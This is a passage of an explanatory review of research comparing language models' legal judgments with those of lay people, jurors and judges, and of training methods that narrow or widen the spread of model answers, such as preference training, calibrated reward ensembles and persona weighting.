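Before running the tests, the researchers also removed answers that lay far outside the middle half of the answers to each question. They call this cautious because it makes people look more like the models. That is true where people varied more than the models, but not on detention. The researchers kept 219 human answers on that question, compared with 247 on repeat pollution. The median was only 10 days, so the answers they removed were almost certainly long periods. Removing them narrowed the human spread on a question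 where the models already varied more.

### Whether different models give the same answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that models also resemble one another in their responses to open-ended requests. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests, converted them into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest score. In 79 per cent of cases, responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river or a weaver.

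It is hard to tell how much of this similarity is excessive, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that Jiang and colleagues had no human responses for comparison. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of response pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. In a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. But the less common metaphors were varied, and changing the prompt made responses more diverse.

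For judgments of reasonableness, the survey by Patel and colleagues is better evidence, because it compares models with people and its numerical answers can be compared without a measure of meaning. It also shows the limits of consulting several models as a kind of jury. On the question of a landlord's notice, a panel of models would add almost nothing to the first answer. On detention, a panel might give varied answers, but the variety could come from how companies trained their models, and there is no reason to expect it to match the variety among people.

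### Whose answers the models resemble

Patel and colleagues also compared each group's pattern of answers across all 25 questions with the models' pattern. The models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a bachelor's degree. The differences were small, at 0.10 standard deviations for sex, 0.20 for age, 0.22 for ethnicity and 0.25 for education. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random set of answers from the more educated group would be closer to the models' answers than one from the less educated group about 57 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

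All four differences are statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than usual because the researchers made thousands of artificial sets of answers by drawing each answer separately from a group's pool. Drawing more sets would make the result look more certain without adding any people. Among the real participants, demographic groups differed significantly on only three questions. Participants with degrees suggested higher attorneys' fees than those without, and every family of models was closer to the participants with degrees. Men and women differed on interest rates and permit prices. Four of the six families were closer to men on interest rates, and none was reliably closer to either sex on permit prices.

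### Which factors matter, and by how much

Arbel asked whether models respond to the facts of a case as people do. A model asked to define reasonableness may just repeat a textbook, and one that sees two versions of a case side by side may guess which answer the researcher wants. Arbel therefore ran every case in a new session, with no memory of the others, and assigned versions of the case at random. Most of the analysis uses the change in scores between versions instead of the raw scores. In some sessions the model played an invented person with a stated age, income, religion and politics.

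Random assignment makes the comparison between versions sound for a given model. But the design doesn't rule out that the models were trained on the original studies, which were already published. Arbel admits that some leakage is possible.

The first experiment repeated Jaeger's negligence cases with seven models and 99 invented people. The second, with eight models, repeated a study by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers about a customer who buys a product only for the reward points. A clerk lies about either what the product is or whether it earns points. Participants rated how much the lie mattered to the customer and how far the customer had consented. The model figures in this table are for sessions with invented people.

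| Change in the case | Rating | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others take the precaution, instead of few | Negligence (0–21) | +5.0 | +9.7 |
| The precaution is worth its cost, instead of not | Negligence (0–21) | +1.1 | +4.4 |
| The lie is about points, instead of the product | Importance (1–7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| The lie is about points, instead of the product | Consent (1–7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

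Each average shifted in the same direction for models as for people, but by a different amount. Common practice affected models' ratings about twice as much as people's, and cost affected them about four times as much, but the type of lie affected their ratings of consent only a third as much. Models also gave much lower consent ratings overall. Even when the lie was about points, their average rating was 2.4, compared with 4.7 for people.

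Arbel suggests that models may have learned from legal texts that cost ought to matter, or that people do care about cost but Jaeger's sample was too small to show it. Jaeger's later experiments, in which cost did affect people's judgments, support the second explanation, though they don't show that models respond to cost by the right amount. When the models played invented people, their judgments moved closer to those of Jaeger's participants on cost but further away on common practice.

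The third experiment concerned a $2.99 fee that a seller had denied charging but had included in the fine print. Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had asked lay people and legal professionals how far the customer consented to the fee, how fair it was and whether a court would enforce it. All eight models gave enforcement the highest rating and fairness the lowest, as lay people did. Arbel takes this as a sign that models have absorbed lay ideas about contracts. But the professionals ranked the three in the same order, so the ranking can't distinguish lay judgment from expert judgment. Five models gave average ratings closer to those of lay people and three gave average ratings closer to those of professionals, a split that chance could easily produce.

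Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than how much it matters. A lawyer choosing which fact to emphasize might find that useful. A developer who wants a model to match the share of people reaching each verdict also needs it to judge how much each fact matters, because a model that overreacts to common practice could make a case that divides people look easy. There was a hint of this problem in the consent experiment. When models answered without a persona, about 73 per cent of their ratings of how much the lie about points mattered were at the top of the scale. When they played invented people, about 42 per cent were.

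### Simulated jurors and newer models

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) ran a related test on 20 newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 500 invented criminal trials. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each model played 12 jurors, whose politics ranged from very conservative to very liberal. Each juror chose a charge or acquitted, both with and without a statement from the defendant.

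These simulated jurors often disagreed. In an average case, the most common verdict accounted for 64.5 per cent of decisions, and only three cases were unanimous. But this spread is weak evidence of whether any one model reproduces human disagreement, because the decisions came from 20 models, 12 assigned political outlooks and two versions of each defendant. Wu also designed the cases to be controversial, and reduced some variation by setting the temperature to 0.2 where possible.

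For 25 of the cases, 12 lay Americans also gave verdicts before and after reading the defendant's statement. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, the statement made their verdicts harsher by 0.29 points on average. It also made the verdicts of 16 of the 20 models harsher, including GPT-5.5's by 0.65 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.87. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts became 0.50 points more lenient. As in Arbel's experiments, most models' verdicts shifted in the same direction as people's but by a different amount. People kept their original verdict 70 per cent of the time, and 15 of the models kept theirs more often than that.

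Twelve people are too few to establish the size of the human effect, and Wu does not present them as a representative jury. The simulated conservatives gave harsher verdicts than the simulated liberals, which fits earlier research on real jurors. But nearly all twelve people described themselves as politically moderate, so their verdicts can't show whether the models exaggerated the gap. The trials were also about criminal guilt, so they are only indirect evidence about reasonable care.

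### Personas in place of people

Researchers also usually ask models to play a described person in silicon sampling, which uses repeated answers from language models in place of a survey. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested how closely such answers follow the description. They gave two models descriptions of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries, then compared the models' answers to 15 questions with each respondent's own.

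The descriptions explained 19 per cent of the variance in people's answers. The variance they explained in the models' answers was much larger, equal to 62 per cent of the total human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Asking the models again did not reproduce the missing differences between similar people, since the variance among repeated answers was only 12 per cent of the human variance that the descriptions left unexplained.

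A simple check of spread could miss this fault. The figures that Suchecki and Florès report imply that Gemini's answers had about 89 per cent of the human variance overall, but most of Gemini's variance came from differences between the descriptions. Simulated jurors with the same fault would divide by background far more than the real people did in the mock trial about the plasterer.

A more recent model also misjudged how much people's opinions vary. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to imitate 2,012 people in Singapore, 30 times each, on questions about immigration and ethics. The model estimated the average answers with moderate accuracy, but it understated the variation and misrepresented which opinions tend to go together.

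Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this last problem. They took each person's full set of survey answers and looked for the most similar simulated person. On two American surveys, all six models they tested left some real people without a close match. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a crude method that picks each answer at random, in proportion to how many real people chose it, and ignores any connection between answers. That method needs human survey results, which developers who rely on silicon sampling are trying to do without.

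## How models compare with judges

Few researchers have given judges and language models the same case file. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 American federal judges which state's law governed a car accident. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same documents to GPT-5. About half of the judges reached the outcome that the researchers counted as correct, while GPT-5 reached it every time.

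### One accident, eight versions

In the invented case, Gary Rodgers crashed while driving his friend Beatrice Parker, severely injuring her. A court had already valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law allowed the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to choose between the two laws, using a previous judge's findings, a memorandum from each side, and the cited cases and statutes.

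Klerman and Spamann varied three things at random. The first was where the court sat. Courts in Wyoming apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a rule. Courts in South Dakota apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is a standard. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident, because South Dakota's highest court had twice chosen the law of the parties' shared home state. The second was whether the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. The third was which party deserved sympathy. For example, a party might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another.

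Three factors with two options each made eight versions of the case, and each judge decided one. Posner and Saran ran every version 25 times at a temperature of 1, the only setting available for GPT-5.

| Court | Accident | Shared home | Sympathetic party | Coded answer | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
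| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Kansas | 4 of 12 |

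Of the 61 judges, 32 (52 per cent) gave the coded answer, compared with all 200 runs of GPT-5. Ten of 13 judges (77 per cent) gave it under the rule and 22 of 48 (46 per cent) under the standard. The group of 13 is very small, and Klerman and Spamann report "at best weak evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favored the sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree.

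### The damages cap

The judges leaned towards Nebraska. Only 31 per cent applied the Kansas cap, although it was the coded answer for 46 per cent of them. A group that picked Nebraska just as often without reading the law would also have scored about 52 per cent.

Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought the cap was unjust. The file described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and the cap would have cut her award by two thirds. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. *Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman, 2023) also found some evidence of a bias towards plaintiffs in real vehicle-accident cases.

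Posner and Saran also think the standard gave judges more cover for avoiding the cap. Under the standard, the share of judges who applied the cap was 17 percentage points below the share for whom it was the coded answer. Under the rule, the gap was 8 points, but only 13 judges decided under the rule, so that gap amounts to a single judge. The written opinions give mixed support. Both judges who avoided the cap under the rule openly relied on an exception for public policy. None of the 17 who avoided it under the standard, when the coded answer was Kansas, mentioned that exception.

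### What counts as an error

South Dakota's standard comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. It lists several connections for a court to consider, including where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centered. Under the standard, a shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that the standard had one right answer. They quote a judge who weighed the connections differently from colleagues who chose Nebraska. That judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and Parker's medical treatment were all there.

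Klerman and Spamann had acknowledged that South Dakota's courts may have turned the shared home into something close to a rule. If so, GPT-5 applied two rules correctly and was not tested on an open question. If the standard left the choice open, its 100 per cent score measures agreement with the researchers' coding, not accuracy. Either way, the result provides little evidence about how well GPT-5 applies a truly open standard.

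However, some departures from the coded answer were mistakes. Of the 26 judges who departed from it under the standard, 14 wrote that the parties lived in different states. They relied on a move after the accident, but the legal test is where the parties lived when it happened. If the other 12 judges' answers were all legitimate, the judges' score would rise from 52 to 72 per cent. The judges' disagreement therefore seems to include both mistakes and differences of judgment, and a developer who trained a model to reproduce all of it would also train the model to make the mistakes.

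The design also varied the content of the law along with its form. The rule always pointed to the place of the accident, and the standard always pointed to the shared home. Judges who preferred the law of the place of the accident would therefore seem to follow rules better than standards. Spamann and Klerman (2023) report in a blog summary that judges under the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident. By the counts above, 26 of 48 did so, a slight tendency at most. To separate form from content, researchers would also need a rule that points to the shared home and a standard that points to the place of the accident.

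### Other models in the same case

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with seven other models, all from 2024 or 2025. Some were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Reasoning model | Runs with the coded answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 92% |
| GPT-4o | No | 90% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 79% |
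| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 50% |

The two most advanced models did best, but among the rest, newer models and reasoning models did not consistently do better. GPT-4o, the oldest, beat two reasoning models and its successor, GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 gave the coded answer every time under the standard and never under the rule. It apparently chose the law of the shared home whatever the court's law required. These results don't show that GPT-4.1 obeys standards and ignores rules, because the standard and the rule differed in content as well as form.

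GPT-4o's mistakes resembled the judges'. All 21 occurred where South Dakota's standard pointed to Kansas and its cap, which is also where most judges departed from the coded answer. Twelve of the 21 opinions made the same error about where the parties lived. Seven mentioned the cap, but none of the judges in that position did.

### Formalists and realists

Posner and Saran had already compared a model with judges, using an earlier experiment. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges the appeal of a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The judges read a precedent that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the commander was presented as either remorseful or defiant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points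 between the remorseful and defiant versions. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the commander's character. When 91 law students later decided the case, they followed the precedent and largely ignored his character.

In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o decided like the students. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful commander, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did 91 per cent of students but only 40 per cent of judges. Telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy, or to reason as a legal realist, did not make it favor the remorseful commander. In 12 of 14 further tests with various models and settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. However, the newer Gemini 3 Pro was further from both groups than GPT-4o was.

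Whether this makes a model a good judge depends on whether judges should decide by legal materials alone. Formalists think they should, and would count GPT-5's 200 answers as a success. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to justice and policy, and many realists think this is right, because a judge who can depart from a rule can prevent an unjust result. A realist might conclude from the same answers that GPT-5 cannot recognize when the law produces injustice.

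Posner and Saran lean towards the realist side. They argue that few people think students are better judges than professionals, so a model that decides like a student is probably worse than a professional too. This assumes that judges departed from the law because of their experience. Some evidence suggests that they did so because they were rushed. Three of the 31 judges in the war-crimes case voted to reverse the conviction although their own reasons supported upholding it, and all the judges in both experiments worked under time pressure, without clerks or colleagues. But the formalist reading also has a problem, because the war-crimes precedent was only persuasive, so the judges were free to disagree with it.

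Posner and Saran would consider AI judges for low-stakes disputes that rules can settle mechanically, with human judges reviewing the decisions. That would leave most questions of reasonable care to people.

### When models change their answers

Other researchers have found models far less consistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, made 500 questions from federal appeals that had split three-judge panels two to one. Each question summarized the facts and presented both sides' best arguments equally strongly. They asked three models each question 20 times, in identical words at temperature zero, and called a model unstable on a question if even one answer differed.

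Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 per cent. The reasoning model o1 was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received, but it had to run at a temperature of 1. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them. The models weighed the arguments differently from run to run.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme treat this instability as a reason for caution. But if the goal is to reproduce the spread of judges' answers, the same figures suggest that a model may vary too little. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 questions, although the judges had disagreed about every one of them.

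The instability also seems a poor guide to how close a case is. If it tracked closeness, different models should be unstable on mostly the same questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. However, every question came from a divided court, so there were few easy cases and a stronger pattern would have been hard to detect. The models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 per cent of answers but with the courts on only 46 to 54 per cent. Agreement among models may therefore come from a shared training history, or a similar response to the same summary, without matching the judges' view.

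Models' answers can also depend on how a question is worded. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested this with 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios. According to *Prompting from the bench* (2025), he found that the answers were unreliable and varied with the model, its training and the way researchers processed its output. The paper itself found that models interpreted legal words differently when a question's format changed. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

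Newer models may do better, but the evidence is limited. Posner and Saran reworded GPT-5's instructions to say it was in an experiment, and it still gave the coded answer every time, but they tried only one rewording of one dispute, not 2,000. Outside law, *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found modern models more robust to wording than researchers had believed, and attributed much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring. But *JudgeSense*, a test of models that grade other models' work, found that the largest and newest models were not the most consistent. Running current models on the 500 appeals questions, which are public, would be a better test than using another car accident case.

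### Zero variation when judges are split

Neither low temperature nor luck alone explains GPT-5's consistency in the accident case, although 25 runs leave some doubt about any single version. A model that gave the other answer 11 per cent of the time would still produce 25 identical answers about one time in 20.

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 was just as consistent under Wyoming's rule, where it misapplied the law every time. A model can also consistently give an answer that most judges reject. Where South Dakota's standard pointed to Kansas, 17 of 23 judges chose Nebraska, but GPT-5 chose Kansas in all 50 runs. Across the four combinations of court and geography, GPT-5's answers were 41 percentage points from the judges' on average, while a coin toss would have been only 21 points away. Tossing a coin is a terrible way to decide cases, so a model's closeness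 to a divided group of judges can't be the only measure of how well it judges.

A model with fixed verdicts might still correctly forecast how judges split. Posner and Saran tested this by asking GPT-4o how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction in the war-crimes case. It predicted 18 (72 per cent) for three of the four versions and 17 for the other. In two of the versions where it predicted 18, the actual shares were 40 and 100 per cent, though only a few judges had decided each version. Posner and Saran report no such forecast from GPT-5.

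## How training and prompting widen or narrow a model's spread

Preference training, a common stage of model training, teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. It also pushes the model toward giving the same verdict every time, though developers rarely intend this. Where people are divided, it can turn a small majority among them into near unanimity in the model's verdicts.

### Why preference training exaggerates majorities

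Preference training usually has three steps. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Suppose a model can answer only "negligent" or "not negligent" about the spill, and 60 per cent of raters prefer "negligent". Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the share of people who prefer answer y to answer y′ depends on the gap between the two scores:

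P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

To predict a share of 0.6, the scores must differ by ln(0.6/0.4), which is ln 1.5 or about 0.41.

Let q be the trained model's probability of answering "negligent", and suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time. If "not negligent" scores zero, training looks for the q that maximizes

q ln 1.5 − β[q ln(2q) + (1 − q) ln(2(1 − q))].

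The first term is the average score. The bracket, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its even start, and β is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, the slope of this expression is zero, so ln 1.5 = β ln(q/(1 − q)), and the odds of answering "negligent" are

q/(1 − q) = 1.5^(1/β).

With β = 1, the odds of a negligence finding are 1.5 to 1, so the model finds negligence 60 per cent of the time, as the raters do. With β = 0.2, the odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the model finds negligence 88 per cent of the time.

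Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general version in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The next table shows how often the trained model would give the majority's answer.

| β | Raters split 60/40 | Raters split 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.9999% |

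At β = 0.01, a model trained on even a 51/49 split among raters would side with the majority 98 per cent of the time. With no penalty, it would always give the higher-scoring answer, an outcome that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse.

The penalty slows this process, but it measures distance from the starting model, not from the raters' split. At β = 1, the trained model matches that split only if the starting model was evenly divided. If the starting model found negligence only 30 per cent of the time, the odds after training would be (0.3/0.7) × 1.5, and the model would find negligence 39 per cent of the time, even though most raters preferred that answer.

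These figures assume that training reaches the best solution, which it may not do in practice. Raters also compare whole answers and may prefer one for its clarity rather than its verdict, so a 60/40 split among jurors may not become a 60/40 split among raters. Patel and colleagues say models' answers about reasonableness are often concentrated within the range of human answers. Preference training would produce that pattern, but other stages of training might too.

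The scores also don't show whether a split reflects firm disagreement or indecision. Most methods covered in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, use only the share of people who prefer each answer. Sixty jurors who firmly blame the shop and forty who firmly excuse it therefore produce the same reward as a hundred undecided jurors who split the same way. Slocum and colleagues concede that exaggerating the majority can help when a split comes from random error, since it works like a majority vote. They trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and cite research that attributes much of that disagreement to noise.

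Their remedy for lost variety, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty in two. One part, with weight α, rewards varied answers, and the other, with weight β, keeps the model's answers likely under the starting model. For the spill, the odds become

(starting odds)^(β/α) × 1.5^(1/α).

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a model that began at 30 per cent would end at 58, close to the raters' 60.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method increased variety with less damage to quality than raising the temperature did. Quality still fell as variety grew, so the best results came from a setting between ordinary training and α = 1. Slocum and colleagues also found better calibration, but they measured it on factual questions with one right answer. That result doesn't show that the model's answers would divide as people's do.

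### Training on the shares themselves

A developer who already knows what share of people chose each answer can train a model directly on those shares. Jo did this with the small Llama model whose temperature he had adjusted. His data were 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with the share of people who chose each option. He trained the model on 70 per cent of the questions, minimizing the cross-entropy between the human shares and the model's probabilities for the option letters.

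After training, the model's average distance from the human answers was 0.13 on questions it had not seen, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Training brought the model almost as close to the human answers as adjusting the temperature separately for each question, and it did not require human answers to the new questions. It is the most straightforward method available for a yes-or-no verdict on negligence.

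Open-ended questions were harder. Jo also used 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read". Contestants on the show guess the most common answers from a survey of 100 people. After training on a tenth of these questions, the model's average total variation distance on new ones fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. The share of new questions on which it produced none of the answers people had given fell from about 30 per cent to 20 per cent. Asking how many minutes a shop may leave a spill is also open-ended, although numbers are easier to compare than words.

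To test how far the training generalizes, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time and measured it on seven others. The model improved in all but one pairing. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, and Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely opinions on the topics are connected. But the model may also have learned to give less extreme probabilities, which would help on almost any topic. A developer who trained on opinion surveys and saw better predictions about spills should check whether changing the temperature would have worked as well.

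After training on the opinion surveys, the model did worse on a test of general knowledge in almost all the subjects Jo plotted. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on that test, but it left about one story in three unfinished. Its jokes had more varied set-ups than before but no punchlines. Because of these side effects, a developer who wants calibrated verdicts might do better to train a separate model for them than to retrain a general assistant.

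The method also needs many cases. Jo's opinion training used about 1,050 questions with known shares, while Jaeger's first negligence experiment had only four cases. Nobody has yet collected judgments of reasonableness on the scale of Jo's training.

### Combining several viewpoints

Other methods get a spread of answers from several models or simulated people, each of which may be fairly predictable. In an early example, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used ratings of how toxic online comments were to train a system to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. A moderator then specified the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system repeatedly drew juries of raters who fitted that description, averaged each jury's predicted ratings, and reported the median of those averages.

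Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset would have supplied. These juries changed the system's decision on 14 per cent of comments, so the choice of jury matters, though the new decisions were not necessarily better. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gave one answer for everyone.

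Gordon and colleagues objected to models that output only the share of people who would give each answer, because a moderator also needs to know who disagrees and why. Their system still reduced the jury's answers to one verdict, though it could show the dissent and estimate how many similar juries would have decided differently. It also needed earlier ratings from every potential juror, which a developer would rarely have from members of the public.

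*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that trains several reward models instead of a single one, with weights that sum to 1. The method requires only pairs of answers and the share of people who preferred each, not who gave which rating. The set of models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the models that score an answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

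For the spill, one reward model with weight 0.6 could prefer "negligent" and another with weight 0.4 could prefer "not negligent". The developer would train a separate language model on each, then send each user's question at random to the first model with probability 0.6 or the second with probability 0.4. Even if preference training made both language models completely one-sided, users would still receive the two verdicts in a ratio of 60 to 40.

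Halpern and colleagues build the set of reward models in stages. They train the first on the shares and each later one on the errors that remain, then recalculate all the weights. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but the number of reward models needed for a given average error does not grow with the number of people.

They tested the method on four datasets of chatbot answers and summaries, one of which used scores from models in place of human ratings. Two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single reward model that always picks the majority's choice. This baseline is weak because it has a squared error of 0.16 on every pair where raters split 60/40, however well it was trained. A single model that gave a probability for each pair would be a stronger baseline. They also ranked sampled answers with each reward model instead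 of training a full language model on each.

Halpern and colleagues also acknowledge that matching people's choices between pairs doesn't guarantee the right shares when there are three or more answers, and that infinitely many sets of reward models can fit the same shares. The two reward models in the spill example would therefore not be evidence of two camps of jurors. On highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than sampling from the public's views.

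Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, avoid training. They start with a survey's questions and the share of people who gave each answer. A model writes up to 300 personas from attributes such as political ideology, adding more where the existing ones answer too uniformly. A regression then picks a smaller group and weights them so that their combined answers match the human shares. The researchers held back 15 per cent of the questions for testing.

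Across 14 American surveys, the average squared error on the held-back questions was 0.014, or a typical gap of roughly 12 percentage points. Personas based on census data had an error of 0.029, even when weighted the same way. Much of the accuracy came from the weights. On a survey about science, replacing them with a simple average raised the error from 0.009 to 0.033.

The personas need not resemble the people they stand in for. Wang and colleagues took personas written for the United States and reweighted them to fit answers from Hong Kong. The reweighted personas matched Hong Kong better overall than personas written for Hong Kong, although the Hong Kong personas did better more often on questions where the two populations differed most. A weight of 0.3 on a persona described as a retired cashier therefore would not mean that 30 per cent of jurors resemble her.

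Wang and colleagues claim only that their method generalizes to new questions within the same survey. A researcher could use it to estimate how people would split over a new spill, but would first have to survey people about many similar accidents.

### Tests on legal decisions

None of the studies that introduced these four methods tested them on a legal standard. The closest study, *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024), collected judges' votes in about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights and compared them with the probabilities of models that predicted whether the court would find a violation. The models' confidence was an acceptable guide to whether their predictions were right, but their probabilities matched the judges' votes poorly. The researchers left ways of improving the match to later work.

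The data contained little disagreement to match. Judges split on only about 7 per cent of the 17,604 pairs of a case and an article of the Convention. In around 60 per cent of the split votes in seven-judge chambers, only one judge dissented. These were also final votes, so they may hide earlier disagreement, as jury verdicts do.

The legal questions somewhat resemble questions of reasonableness, because the drafters worded the Convention flexibly so that judges could adapt it to different countries. But whether a state violated someone's rights is a different question from whether a shop took enough care. Xu and colleagues also used models that classify cases from a description of the facts, so their weak result is not good evidence about current language models.

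Posner and Saran considered training GPT-4o to decide more like the judges in the war-crimes case but decided against it. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their reasons, so a model trained on published opinions would be unlikely to learn its effect. Training on the outcomes might teach the model that remorseful defendants do better, but they saw no reason to expect a lesson from one unusual case to carry over to others. They also note that fine-tuning involves many contestable choices. Training on the share of judges who reached each outcome would avoid the first problem, because the shares reflect the influence of sympathy whether or not judges admit it, but there would still be no reason to expect the lesson from a single case to carry over.

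### Narrowing disagreement on purpose

Some researchers want less variation, because AI graders that disagree about what a written principle requires produce inconsistent training data. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two remedies from law: telling the graders how to interpret the principle and rewriting the principle itself.

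They measured disagreement with a panel of five openly available models, two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama. Each model said whether a chatbot's response complied with a principle. If P(y) is the share of the panel that gave answer y, the entropy is

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

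The researchers adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and selected 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. They first tested every principle on 1,000 of the conversations. On 20 of the principles, the models split in more than half of the conversations. The most divisive principle required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and the models split on it 94 per cent of the time.

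Some of this disagreement may come from how He and colleagues adapted Anthropic's principles. The original principles are for choosing which of two responses better serves some value, but the adapted versions are requirements that a single response must meet. A model can easily pick which of two replies shows more respect for equality, but it is much less clear whether a correct spreadsheet formula "recognizes" equality at all. Two judges might answer that question differently even if they hold the same views about equality.

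For the five most divisive principles, the researchers reran all 5,000 conversations with instructions on how to interpret the text. The instructions covered 12 methods adapted from the canons that American lawyers use to interpret statutes. The narrow method, for example, was to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and the broad method was to serve the principle's purpose. The table gives the panel's average entropy.

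| What the response must do | No method | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Be cautious and conservative | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

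Most of the instructions reduced disagreement, but no method worked best for every principle. In three of the 60 combinations of method and principle, average entropy was slightly higher than with no method, by about as much as the margin of error. Instructions could also create disputes where the panel had agreed. For the principle about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 methods increased disagreement in the undisputed conversations more than they reduced it in the disputed ones, with the two groups weighted equally. Average entropy still fell because most of the conversations were initially disputed.

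Limiting the methods available to judges can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that in theory it can't. If nine of 12 methods lead to "yes" and three lead to "no", the entropy is 0.81 bits. Keeping only three methods for each answer raises it to 1 bit.

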